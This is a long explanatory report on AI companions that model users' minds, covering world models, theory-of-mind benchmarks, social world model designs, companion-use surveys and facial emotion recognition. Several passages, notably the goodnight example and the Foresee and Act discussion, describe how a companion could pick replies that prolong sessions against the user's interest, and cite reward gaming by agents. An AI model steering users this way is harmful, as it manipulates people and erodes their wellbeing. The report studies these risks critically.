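# AI companions that model human feelings and relationships: persuasion, manipulation and social norms

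## World models, AI companions and the argument for concern

AI companions are AI systems that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies, such as the makers of Replika and Character.AI, sell them for that purpose, but people also use general chatbots such as ChatGPT this way. These systems mostly run on language models, which learn from large amounts of text how to continue a conversation. A separate line of AI research works on world models. A world model is the part of an AI system that predicts how its surroundings will change, including in response to the system's own actions. Most world models so far deal with physical things. Ben Bariach's essay *When AI & Human Worlds Collide*, published in Noema magazine in January 2026, considers what would follow if they dealt with people too. A system with a social world model would track people's mental states and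 relationships and predict their reactions. Bariach wrote that this could make AI companions more responsive and also more persuasive, and he was therefore concerned about manipulation and about the social norms that companions might amplify.

### How a world model works

A robot arm without a world model learns to move a cup across a table from real attempts, its own or someone else's, and some of those attempts break the cup. With a world model, it can try the movements in simulation first. The model takes a description of the present state (cup upright, ten centimetres from the edge) and a possible action (a push to the left at a certain speed) and predicts the next state. It does this by estimating p(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. Feeding each prediction back in as the present state gives a forecast several steps long. The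 robot can then compare the forecasts for a dozen different pushes and carry out the push with the best predicted outcome.

A world model can forecast what will happen without producing a picture of it. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who left Meta to start a company devoted to world models, thinks that predicting every pixel wastes effort on irrelevant and unpredictable detail. Bariach points out that a person who sees a cup fall does not need to picture each shard to know that it will break.

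In 1943 Kenneth Craik, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), proposed that organisms carry "small-scale models" of reality in their heads and use them to simulate what might happen. AI and robotics researchers took up the phrase "world model" in the 1970s and 1980s, but their work stayed mostly theoretical because they lacked the tools.

In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber demonstrated an agent with three parts. The first compressed each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers, the second predicted the next list from the current one and the agent's action, and the third, a very small network, chose the action. The agent learned to drive in a car-racing game. In a second experiment, it had to dodge fireballs in a game based on the shooter Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the third part entirely inside the second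 part's predictions, which they called a dream, and then moved it to the actual game, where it played well. In some versions, however, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters in the dream from firing, which did not work in the actual game. Making the dream more random reduced the problem. An agent that plans with a model of its surroundings can exploit the model's mistakes, and there is no obvious reason why this would not also happen with a model of a person.

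### From predicting objects to predicting people

What a person does next depends mostly on mental states such as beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions, which an observer has to infer from words, expressions and behaviour. MIT Media Lab describes an agent that answers calls to a crisis line and has the goal of reducing the caller's anxiety and resistance and increasing trust. The agent would have to estimate the caller's trust from the conversation, then predict how it would change after each thing the agent might say next. This is the same scheme the robot used for the cup, except that part of the state s is now a guess about someone's mind and the action a is a remark. Formal social world models represent that hidden part of the state explicitly.

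Platnick, Alirezaie and Rahnama argue in *Imagine, Don't Narrate* that current AI agents, though skilled at long digital tasks, cannot plan in this way during a live conversation. An agent that forecasts by writing out possible futures as text cannot finish before its turn to speak. Removing that obstacle would help agents plan for any purpose. Calming a frightened caller and talking a lonely subscriber out of cancelling both require predicting how the person will take each possible remark, and the two tasks differ mainly in their goal.

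Psychologists have studied the human form of this ability for decades under the name theory of mind, meaning the ability to explain, predict or influence behaviour by attributing mental states to others. The best-known test of it is the Sally-Anne task, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used with children in 1985. An experimenter acts out a scene with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is gone, Anne moves it to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally still believes the marble is there. A child who says "the box" has predicted Sally's behaviour from where the marble is, without accounting for her belief. The experimenter also asks two control questions, where the marble is now and where it was at the start, to check that the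 child has followed the story. In the 1985 study, 23 of 27 typically developing preschool children passed, compared with 4 of 20 autistic children.

The Sally-Anne test uses a false belief because, if Sally's belief were true, a child could predict her behaviour just by looking at the room, without considering what she believes. Similarly, suppose a companion's user is hurt because a friend seemed to ignore an invitation, but the friend never received it. The user will act as if they had been snubbed, so a companion that considered only the facts would predict the wrong behaviour. One that tracked the false belief could correct it or leave it in place. However, a child or a machine could pass the test without any notion of belief, by following the rule "people look for things where they last saw them". This possibility is much harder to rule out for a machine trained on many stories about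 Sally.

### Who uses AI companions

In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) define a companion as any AI system that provides companionship for a human, whatever its designer intended and even if the person also uses it for practical ends. They require only that the bond seem supportive and caring to the human, and take no position on whether the system benefits from it. This definition fits how people use chatbots better than one based on products would. But the same chatbot can be a companion for one user and a spreadsheet helper for another, so anyone counting companion users has to decide which uses qualify.

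The largest recent survey of young people comes from Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab, which questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. However, about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Opinions of AI friends varied widely by country. Nearly half of the Australians who had one rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

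British adults report a similar level of use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 participants, a sample that matched the UK census, taken before a randomised trial of AI systems that seek a bond with the user. A third (33%) said they had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous twelve months. Regular use was much rarer, at 8% weekly and 4% daily. Most (68%) had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and 5% had used AI designed for companionship. A law or study that covered only purpose-built apps would therefore miss most of this use.

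Two US surveys give different figures for AI companion use largely because one of them counts people who use AI for amusement. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of US adults say they use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, the first figure is about one in five, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University, classes 27% of adult internet users as AI companion users. It counts anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, one of which was amusement. Of this group, 66% reported using AI for amusement, 32% had discussed their feelings with it and 20% had turned to it when lonely. The last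 two shares come to roughly 9% and 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's 10% and 4%.

Even in Elon's broad group, 31% consider their chatbot a friend, and 39% agree that AI understands them better than most people do. The second figure measures how many people feel understood, and a system could produce that feeling without an accurate picture of the person.

### What Bariach argues

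Bariach works on the philosophy and governance of AI at the University of Oxford and has spent more than a decade in policy roles at AI laboratories and technology companies. Most of the essay is about robots, games and wearable devices. Only a couple of paragraphs cover social modelling, which Bariach calls "the more speculative frontier". He reasons that world models learn which patterns precede which outcomes, and that a furrowed brow is just another pattern to a machine learning system, so nothing in principle stops the same methods from working on social life. A system with such a model might sense discomfort before anyone voices it, adjust its tone, or react to micro-expressions, the facial movements lasting a fraction of a second that many people believe reveal concealed emotions. Some researchers already write of "mental world models" that would cover a user's emotions and relationships.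 Bariach suggests that this kind of modelling could make companions more responsive and more persuasive, which raises his worries about manipulation and social norms. He offers no experiment and makes no forecast, and presents these developments only as things that could happen.

Other parts of the essay support this worry. World models tend to lose rare cases first, and a model of people with that fault would presumably serve unusual people worst. An agent also learns whatever its reward measures. Bariach's example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for taking out the rubbish, so it brings the rubbish back in to take it out again. A companion rewarded for long conversations could similarly learn to make leaving difficult, though Bariach does not draw this parallel. He also mentions that wearable companions could gather behavioural data on a new scale, and that reliable predictions may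 encourage people to hand over more of their decisions to machines.

Despite these concerns, Bariach thinks the benefits of world models "may far outweigh their risks" and says that too much caution would also be a moral failure. He expects that they could make transport safer, let surgical robots rehearse a procedure many times before the first patient, take over dangerous and dirty work, and perhaps speed up scientific discovery. He treats the decision to build world models in general as more or less made, and the remaining question as how to design them. He is more guarded about social modelling, and asks "whether and how" people want to pursue it.

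He wants that discussion now because of the Collingridge dilemma: by the time a technology's consequences are plain, it is often too entrenched to change. The other half of the dilemma, which weighs somewhat against him, is that nobody knows the consequences early on, when change is still easy. Most of the evidence for an argument about companions with social world models therefore has to come from companions that already exist.

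### The five premises

Bariach gets from modelling people to worrying about norms in very few words. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. AI systems can infer people's mental states.
2. Doing so makes them more responsive, which is to say that their replies fit a person's state and needs better, and the person feels that they do.
3. Doing so also makes them more persuasive, that is, better at changing what a person believes or does.
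4. The persuasion may become manipulation, which works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason about the choice.
5. Use at scale favours some social norms over others, a social norm being a shared expectation about how people in a group or relationship behave or ought to behave.

These claims can be true or false independently. The first might be true of what people write but false of their facial expressions. The second could be true even if the first is false, since a warm and fairly generic reply may feel fitting to almost anyone who is upset. A chatbot might persuade people by giving everyone the same well-chosen facts, without modelling the individual. Manipulation does not require much persuasive skill, since a clumsy appeal to guilt may be enough when a lonely person tries to log off. A system that tells millions of people to confront a friend who has hurt them, or to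 let it go, could shift norms of friendship without any information about the friends involved.

The worry about manipulation, as Bariach states it, needs the first, third and fourth premises together, because it concerns manipulation that modelling makes possible. An experiment in which a chatbot changes people's minds therefore supports the third premise only if it also shows that information about the person made a difference, for instance by running the same chatbot with and without that information. The worry about norms could hold even if the other four premises were false.

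The systems in the argument also differ from those in use. Bariach says that language models have some implicit representation of the world, while world models represent it explicitly so that they can test actions before taking them. Today's companions are mostly language models. Findings about them apply directly to people who now confide in ChatGPT, but extending those findings to a companion with a full social world model requires assuming that better prediction would strengthen the same effects.

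## How a system represents and predicts a person's mind

A companion that plans its remarks needs to record what the user knows, wants and feels, and predict how these will change after each remark. *Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model could do both. It deals with small groups of people or AI agents, whereas *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses "social world models" to mean models of how collective beliefs shift after news events.

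### The formulation

Zhou and colleagues start from the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, a standard way to describe several agents acting in one world. In a Markov process, the next state depends only on the present state and on what the agents do in it. The process is partially observable because each agent sees only part of the state, and decentralised because each agent chooses its own actions. Their version has five parts:

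- a set of possible states, S
- a set of actions, A, from which every agent takes one at each step (doing nothing counts)
- a set of observations, O, one for each agent at each step
- a transition function, T, which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and everyone's actions
- an observation function, Ω, which gives the probability of each observation, given the state and the actions

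Zhou and colleagues give each agent two kinds of observations. External observations, such as seeing someone leave the room, are like what a robot's sensors pick up. Introspective observations are the agent's own beliefs, goals, moral values and emotions. Zhou and colleagues also count mental steps that nobody else can see, such as recalling a memory or revising a belief, as actions. An agent chooses what to do based on its memory and current observations. A companion cannot see the user's introspective observations, so it has to guess them.

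A social world model belonging to agent i then makes two predictions:

- p(a₋ᵢ | s), the probability of each thing the other agents might do in state s
- p(s′ | s, a₋ᵢ, aᵢ), the probability of each next state s′, given what the others do and what agent i does

If agent i is a companion with one user, p(a₋ᵢ | s) describes what the user is likely to do next, and p(s′ | s, a₋ᵢ, aᵢ) describes what the situation is likely to be afterwards, including the user's beliefs and mood. Zhou and colleagues prompt a language model to write a plausible next state rather than calculating these probabilities, so the formulas describe the model's task more than its method.

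A standard Dec-POMDP also has a reward function that scores outcomes, which Zhou and colleagues leave out. Their social world model predicts what will follow a remark but does not rank the results, so the agent's goal has to come from outside the model.

People are harder to predict than physical objects, and better sensors would not solve the problem. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) lists three reasons: mental states are hidden, people's beliefs about a social situation change that situation, and shared norms partly determine what happens next. For example, a user who starts to suspect that a companion flatters everyone will trust its next compliment less, and a model that learned from unsuspecting users would mispredict that user's reaction.

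### A story in structured form

Zhou and colleagues' format for recording a social state is called S³AP (Structured Social Simulation Analysis Protocol). Each time step has a label, a description of the state, and separate entries for what each agent observes and does. A tag separates mental states from things others could see. Within a step, observations come before actions.

In the earlier imagined case of the friend who never received an invitation, Nadia emails Tom on Tuesday to invite him to her birthday dinner, and the email lands in his spam folder. He does not come to the dinner on Friday, and on Monday he greets her cheerfully at work. A language model working as a parser might turn these events into the following record.

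| Step | State | Nadia observes | Tom observes | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Nadia is planning a dinner for Friday | The whole state. Mental state: wants Tom to come | Nothing | Nadia emails Tom an invitation |
| Friday | The email is in Tom's spam folder and the dinner has begun | Tom is absent and has not replied. Mental state: believes he ignored her, feels hurt | Nothing | Nadia carries on with the dinner |
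| Monday | Nadia and Tom are both at work | Tom is there. Mental state: still hurt | Nadia is there. Mental state: knows of no dinner, in a good mood | Tom greets Nadia cheerfully |

A model can use Monday's row to predict that Nadia will answer coldly and that Tom will be puzzled. But the parser inferred that Nadia feels hurt, which is not stated in the story, and she might equally have assumed that Tom was ill. An ideal agent in a Dec-POMDP would assign some probability to each possibility, but S³AP does not require the parser to record any doubt.

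Zhou and colleagues tested whether such records help by running seven language models on five tests of social reasoning. A parser converted each story into an S³AP record without seeing the question. Each model then answered the question with the story and the record, and again with the story alone. Both times it was told to reason step by step. The figures below are averages over the seven models.

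| Test | What it asks about | Correct without record | Correct with record |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Where a character thinks an object is | 87% | 93% |
| ParaToMi | The same, in more varied wording | 84% | 90% |
| HiToM | Beliefs about other people's beliefs | 75% | 77% |
| FANToM | Who knows what in a conversation that people join and leave | 39% | 50% |
| MMToM-QA | Goals and beliefs of someone searching a home | 57% | 60% |

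The record improved results in 30 of the 35 pairings of model and test, though the gain on HiToM was small enough to be due to chance. The largest improvement for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from late 2024, was on FANToM, where its score rose from 41.5% to 62.3%, a relative gain of about 50% (the abstract gives 51%). FANToM scores look low partly because Zhou and colleagues counted a conversation as solved only if the model answered every question about it correctly. According to *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026), people answer 87.5% of FANToM's individual questions correctly but also do noticeably worse when scored on whole conversations.

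The improvement came from the record's content, since accuracy barely changed when Zhou and colleagues rewrote the same fields as a plain bulleted list. The choice of parsing model also mattered less than one might expect. o3-mini was worse than o1 at answering ParaToMi questions, yet its records raised o1's accuracy from 83.5% to 94.3%, more than o1's own records did. In a sample of 64 questions that o1 still got wrong using its own records, about 80% of the errors came from the record and 8% purely from the reasoning. Similarly, a companion with the wrong picture of its user would give the wrong reply even if it reasoned well.

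The format may account for only part of these gains. Zhou and colleagues gave the parser some of the tests' conventions, such as that characters see everything that happens in their room and nothing elsewhere. The prompt for answering the questions did not contain these rules, so the models may have done better partly because they learned them from the record. Nobody can give a companion equivalent rules for what its user has noticed.

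### Foresee and Act

The tests above ask a model to explain a finished story. To use the same format during a conversation, Zhou and colleagues wrote an algorithm called Foresee and Act:

1. The agent drafts an action from the conversation so far.
2. A social world model predicts the next state, including how the other person might interpret the draft.
3. The agent receives the draft and the prediction, and writes a revised action.

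Suppose Nadia tells her companion about the dinner, and the companion drafts "That was rude of him. You deserve better friends." It predicts that this reply would make Nadia more certain that Tom snubbed her and less likely to ask him about it. If the companion's goal is to help her keep her friends, it could revise the draft to "Could the invitation have gone astray?" If its goal is for Nadia to rely on it more, the prediction gives it a reason to keep the draft. Zhou and colleagues prompt the agent to revise its draft using the predicted mental states "to generate better actions for achieving your goal", where "your" refers to the agent.

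Foresee and Act is simpler than the robot's planning with the cup because it drafts one action and forecasts one step, without comparing several futures. Zhou and colleagues limited the forecast to one step because errors accumulate in longer forecasts and each step requires another call to a language model.

They tested it on SOTOPIA, where two AI agents role-play a social situation, each with a private goal, and an evaluator scores how far each achieved its goal from 0 to 10. They ran 100 simulations from SOTOPIA-hard, its harder subset, always with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the partner. Adding a social world model improved scores for most of the combinations they tried, by up to 18%, while others stayed level or got worse. Here too, the model that was better at conversation was not better at forecasting. GPT-4.1 scored 6.04 as an agent and Meta's Llama 4 only 4.52, but agents did about equally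 well using forecasts from GPT-4.1 (6.34) or Llama 4 (6.36).

Zhou and colleagues then compared cooperative and competitive situations, using o1 as the agent and its successor, o3, to make the forecasts. Scores rose in both, but more in the competitive situations. The researchers think the forecasts may have given the agent information about what its partner wanted. If so, an agent benefits most from modelling the person it is talking to when their interests conflict. This matters for companions whose makers earn more when users stay longer, although the experiment used only one pair of models and the agent's partner was also a language model.

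### How current models do

Newer models outperform the ones in these experiments, and some of the tests have become too easy to be useful. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 100% on Hi-ToM with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Its method handles beliefs about beliefs by rebuilding the story from one point of view inside another. To answer what Tom thinks Nadia believes, it keeps what Tom observed, fills the gaps with what he already believed, then repeats the process for Nadia within Tom's version. This reduces the problem to an ordinary question about where things are. The perfect score was achieved by the model and the method together, and it depends on stories with clear rules about who can see what.

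*SocialRL* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, without an added world model, had an average goal score of 7.99 on SOTOPIA-hard. The score ranged from 8.77 with a small Qwen model as the partner to 6.95 with another copy of GPT-5.5. Zhou and colleagues used a different partner, so the average is only roughly comparable with GPT-4.1's 6.04.

Agents can also get a high SOTOPIA score when the result is bad. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, built 180 scenarios in which two agents have to agree on a plan and each has private information. In one, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with tomorrow's client pitch. Either she can attend and wants him to review her slides, or she cannot and needs him to present. Promising to take over sounds supportive in both versions, but it is the wrong plan if she can attend. After each conversation, the two agents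 separately record what they agreed, a program checks that the records match and that the plan suits both agents, and a language model checks that the conversation supports the plan.

Of the conversations that SOTOPIA's scoring rated 8 or more out of 10 for achieving the goal, 36% failed these checks. GPT-4o had an average goal rating of 9.12 but succeeded in only 51% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra was rated 9.75 and succeeded in 81%, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest success rate, 82.5%. The strongest current models are therefore much better than GPT-4o at reaching a plan that suits both sides, but the difference in ratings is small. Other models have hardly improved. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, was rated 9.61 but succeeded in only 52% of tasks. Some of the remaining failures may be due to the partner, since every model had to reach agreement with the same small model, Qwen3-8B. The result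 also casts some doubt on the 18% gain from Foresee and Act, which was measured with ratings of the same kind.

All of these tests use characters whose private thoughts were written in advance. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) instead asked 1,058 people to note their thoughts privately while they used a chatbot for everyday tasks. The participants made 10,174 notes about why they sent each message and how they reacted to each reply. One person's request for help preparing for a trip looked routine, but the note showed that the person was an inexperienced traveller and anxious about the trip. The chatbot replied with a standard checklist. This disappointed the person, who asked for something more structured without mentioning the disappointment.

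Jin and colleagues found that leading models had difficulty inferring such thoughts from the conversation. Giving a model the notes improved its predictions of what users would do by 41.7%. The thoughts therefore contain a lot of information that a companion could use but that current models mostly miss. However, the participants spent ten minutes on each task, and a companion that has talked with someone every night for a year has far more conversation to draw on.

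### Three other designs

In *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), Fung, Bachrach and colleagues at Meta propose a "mental world model" that represents a person's beliefs, goals, intentions and emotions, and they suggest adding attention and memory. They want it for avatars, robots and smart glasses, which could draw on facial cues and other input from cameras and microphones as well as words. An agent with such a model could notice that the user is wrong about where something is, offer help before being asked, or predict how a message will make the user feel and revise the message. Fung and colleagues also want agents to choose conversational moves strategically to guide users towards the users' own goals. The paper reports no experiment in which an agent used the model to plan a conversation with a person.

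The Cognitive World Model, or CogWM, is a working system. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive World Model for Progressive BDI/E Trajectory Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, describe a user's state as beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions. After the invitation goes unanswered, Nadia's belief might be that Tom ignored her, her desire an apology, her intention to avoid him and her emotion hurt. CogWM takes the user's profile, the task, the conversation so far and the previous state, and predicts the new state along with the user's next words:

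(P, C, H, Sₜ₋₁) → (Sₜ, Uₜ)

Here P is the profile, C the task, H the history, S the state and U what the user says. Ma and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 150,000 user turns from everyday chat, emotional support, charity fundraising and product or media recommendation. They use the model to simulate users when evaluating chatbots, but a companion could in principle use the same predictor to choose its replies.

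CogWM predicted the labelled emotion correctly 77.6% of the time, compared with 36.4% for GPT-5.5. This gap probably exaggerates the difference in understanding. The labels are annotators' inferences, made with access to the whole conversation, and CogWM was trained on thousands of these labels, while GPT-5.5 had to infer how annotators assigned them. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to check the inferred states against what people actually experience.

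MIT's Social-JEPA, the system behind Platnick and colleagues' work on live conversation, turns the conversation into a list of numbers instead of describing the state in words. It then predicts that list several steps ahead for each strategy the agent might adopt. In an example from MIT Media Lab, offering a crisis caller a more logical way to see the problem may reduce confusion when the caller's resistance is low, but make the caller defensive when it is high. The agent therefore has to compare the likely effects of reframing the problem and, say, validating the caller's feelings, given the caller's current state.

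Platnick and colleagues tested Social-JEPA in an artificial setting where, unlike with a real person, they knew the true hidden state at every step. It forecast that state 2.8 to 3.9 times more accurately than models that write out possible futures, and more than a thousand times faster. The speed makes planning within a conversational turn feasible, but nobody can read the forecast. An investigator could see in an S³AP record that a companion had noted its user's loneliness before suggesting a longer chat, whereas Social-JEPA would spread that information across unlabeled numbers.

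### Explicit and implicit models

All four designs are explicit, meaning they have a separate component that represents or predicts the person's state. An ordinary chatbot has no such component, but it may still have learned something about people's mental states, because predicting the next word of a conversation is easier with some idea of what the speakers believe and want.

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that language models form general representations of minds and use them for several tasks. Across 48 open models, scores on theory of mind tests correlated (r = 0.68) with scores on pragmatics, the understanding of what speakers mean beyond their literal words. A model's theory of mind score predicted its pragmatics score better than its general language ability did. The researchers also searched inside the models for units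 more active during stories about mental states than during matched control stories, and tested whether the two abilities share machinery. They call the evidence for shared machinery suggestive. It fits the idea of general representations, but the correlation could also come from general intelligence, which their main statistical comparison did not control for.

There is also a theoretical argument. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, cite a result from Google DeepMind that any agent able to complete tasks of many steps must implicitly contain an approximate model of its environment. In the form they give, the error in a probability p that the agent's implicit model assigns to an event is at most

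√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the number of steps and δ is the failure rate. For p = 0.5 and tasks of 51 steps, an agent that never fails has an error of at most 0.10. With a failure rate of 90%, the limit rises to about 0.32. The guarantee is therefore strong only for agents that reliably succeed at long tasks, and nobody has shown that chatbots do so when the task is to change someone's mood or mind.

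Ma and colleagues conclude the opposite, that a model cannot pick up users' mental states from language alone. They trained a second version of CogWM on the same conversations, but only to produce the user's words, and it named the right emotion 12.2% of the time. The experiment does not show this, because the second version was never trained to name emotions, and a model can hold information that does not appear in its text. Platnick and colleagues found such a gap in their text-writing models. The models had learned the hidden dynamics internally, but 89% to 100% of that signal was missing from the text they wrote five steps ahead.

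A companion without an explicit social world model can still have information about the user's state. An explicit model lets the system test remarks before making them, and gives designers a definite place to put the objective.

### One predictor and two objectives

To choose a reply the way the robot chose a push, a system has to start each forecast from the same mental state. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) uses a simulated user whose beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions stay fixed as the starting point for different replies.

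Imagine a companion that does the same with its user. It is late, the user has an early shift, and earlier in the evening the two of them talked about a quarrel with the user's sister. The user types "I'm exhausted, goodnight." The companion considers two replies:

- Reply A: "Goodnight. I hope the shift goes well."
- Reply B: "Goodnight! Did you ever decide what to say to your sister?"

In an example with invented numbers, a companion's social world model predicts how likely the user is to log off at once, stay for about 10 minutes or stay for about 40. The companion then calculates the expected score of each reply, which is the sum over outcomes of p(s′ | s, a) × U(s′). Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of outcome s′ given the current state s and the reply a, and U(s′) is that outcome's score under the companion's objective. The objective could be the user's rest, scored 1 for logging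 off at once, 0.8 for staying 10 minutes and 0.2 for staying 40, or it could be session length, scored in extra minutes.

| Reply | Logs off at once | Stays 10 minutes | Stays 40 minutes | Expected rest | Expected extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 1.6 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 11.5 |

For reply B, expected rest is 0.45 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.77, and expected extra time is 0.35 × 10 + 0.20 × 40 = 11.5 minutes. A companion that maximises rest sends reply A, and one that maximises session length sends reply B. Both use the same model of the user and make the same predictions, so their choices differ only because their objectives do.

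Reply B is sometimes better for the user. If the user is so worried about the quarrel that they would lie awake after logging off at once, that outcome scores 0.5 for rest instead of 1. With the other numbers unchanged, reply A scores 0.52 and reply B 0.55, so the companion that scores replies for rest asks about the sister, as the other companion does. Someone who saw only this conversation could not tell the two apart. Over many conversations, the companion that scores for rest would mostly ask people who need to talk, while the other would ask anyone likely to answer.

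A more accurate predictor would help one companion recognise which users are worried and help the other find the topic users find hardest to leave. This matters even if companies don't write either objective into a formula, because training a chatbot on ratings or usage can still favour one kind of reply.

Ma and colleagues saw a similar split between objectives when chatbots tried to persuade CogWM's simulated users to donate to charity. Most of the chatbots did well on the donation measure, but the users' emotional scores fell. An evaluation based only on donations would not have penalized that drop.

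### Testing the predictions on people

The goodnight example assumes that the probabilities are right. A company might estimate them from old conversations, but those estimates could be wrong. If the companion mostly asked about family quarrels when users already seemed talkative, many of the conversations that followed would have been long anyway. The company would then overestimate how much the question prolongs a conversation with someone who is tired.

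In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026), Jiang and Wang state the problem in the notation of causal inference. Logs give P(Y | h, a), the probability of response Y after history h when someone happened to choose action a. To choose an action, a system needs P(Y | h, do(a)), the probability of Y if the system itself sets the action to a. The surest way to measure the difference between the two probabilities is to assign the system's replies at random.

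Jiang and Wang reviewed 113 works published between 1999 and 2026 to see which had tested a forecast of how a person would respond to an action. To qualify, the system or experimenter had to choose the action, a real person had to respond, and the researchers had to compare the forecast with the response. Only two works met all three conditions in their main experiment. One tested predictions of how learners would respond to moves in an educational game, and the other tested predictions of how much people would trust a robot after seeing it succeed or fail. Jiang and Wang also checked every experiment in the 25 works on language models, and none qualified. Their sample does not cover the whole field, and they do not conclude that language models lack the ability. But published evidence that a language model can forecast how a person will react to its next remark is at best very scarce.

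Jiang and Wang propose a negotiation test that would fill the gap. The system has two prepared messages, a concession and the same offer with a justification. It records the probability p that the person will accept each one, then sends one at random at a fixed point in the negotiation. The score is the squared error (p − Y)², where Y is 1 if the person accepts and 0 otherwise. To count as modelling the person's response, the forecast has to beat a predictor that uses only the conversation and another that uses only which message the system sent. The same design would work for reply A and reply B, with logging off in place of accepting.

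Passing such a test would not guarantee good decisions. In the educational game, the researchers found a model that predicted learners' responses better, but the teaching strategy they chose with it earned a lower reward.

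## Reading emotion from faces, voices and micro-expressions

A companion with a camera and a microphone can use the user's face and voice as well as their words. It can sense unspoken discomfort from the face, as Bariach imagines, only if it measures the face accurately and the face reveals what the person feels. Machines now measure faces fairly well, at least in good conditions, but it is far less certain how much a face reveals about what someone feels.

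### Micro-expressions

In the 1960s the psychotherapy researchers Ernest Haggard and Kenneth Isaacs ran films of therapy sessions in slow motion, looking for nonverbal signals between patient and therapist. They noticed expressions that came and went too quickly to see at normal speed. In 1966 they described these as "micromomentary" expressions and took them for signs of feelings that the patients had repressed. The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen took up the idea in 1969 in their work on deception. One of their films showed a psychiatric patient telling her doctor that she felt better. She later admitted that she had been hiding a plan to kill herself. In slow motion they found a look of despair that almost immediately gave way to a smile. They argued that an emotion someone is trying to hide can "leak" onto the face for a moment before the person suppresses it.

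Ekman usually defined a micro-expression as a facial expression lasting between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second, though many researchers now accept anything up to half a second. A webcam recording 30 frames a second would catch the shortest micro-expressions in one or two frames. Researchers who study them mostly use cameras that record 100 or 200 frames a second.

Micro-expressions are also rare. In *Reading Between the Lies*, Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke (2008) showed people emotional pictures and asked them to respond with a genuine or a false expression. They examined 697 expressions frame by frame and found micro-expressions in 2% of them, from about a fifth of the participants. Every participant showed an inconsistent emotion at least once, but usually for longer than a micro-expression lasts. A companion would probably learn more from these longer expressions.

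### From video to an emotion label

A typical recognition system works in three steps:

1. It finds the face in each frame, marks points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and rotates and scales the picture so that a turn of the head does not look like a change of expression.
2. It measures which parts of the face have moved, and how far.
3. It gives a probability to each label on a list, such as anger or surprise, and usually reports the most probable one.

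Many systems measure facial movements in action units. These units come from the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), a catalogue of visible facial movements that Ekman and Friesen published in 1978. For example, action unit 4 lowers the brow, and action unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response*, a review of 55 studies of reactions to consumer products, counts nine units for the upper face and 18 for the lower face, plus separate codes for the head and eyes.

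The Facial Action Coding System (FACS) has no emotion labels. A coder can correctly record action unit 4, the lowering of the brows, without knowing whether the person is angry, puzzled or facing the sun. Researchers who want to infer an emotion have to add further rules, and the review found that some studies had done so in ways that did not agree with FACS. Voice systems measure pitch, loudness, speed and pauses, and they have the same problem because people raise their voices on a bad phone line as well as in anger.

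The usual test for micro-expression systems combines three collections of short clips of people trying to keep a straight face while watching emotional videos. Participants in one collection, SMIC, were told that anyone whose feelings showed would have to fill in a questionnaire of more than 500 questions. *HTNet for Micro-Expression Recognition* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports some of the better results on this test. The system works out how each point moves between the frame where a movement starts and the frame where it peaks, and analyses the areas around each eye and each side of the mouth.

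| Dataset | Clips used | Participants | Frames per second | HTNet's F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | 164 | 16, from three ethnic groups | 100 | 0.80 |
| CASME II | 145 | 24, young Chinese adults | 200 | 0.95 |
| SAMM | 133 | 28, from an ethnically mixed group | 200 | 0.81 |
| All three | 442 | 68 | | 0.86 |

The F1 score combines two kinds of success:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision (P) is how often the system is right when it applies a label, and recall (R) is how often it applies the label to clips that should have it. The scores in the table are averages over the possible labels.

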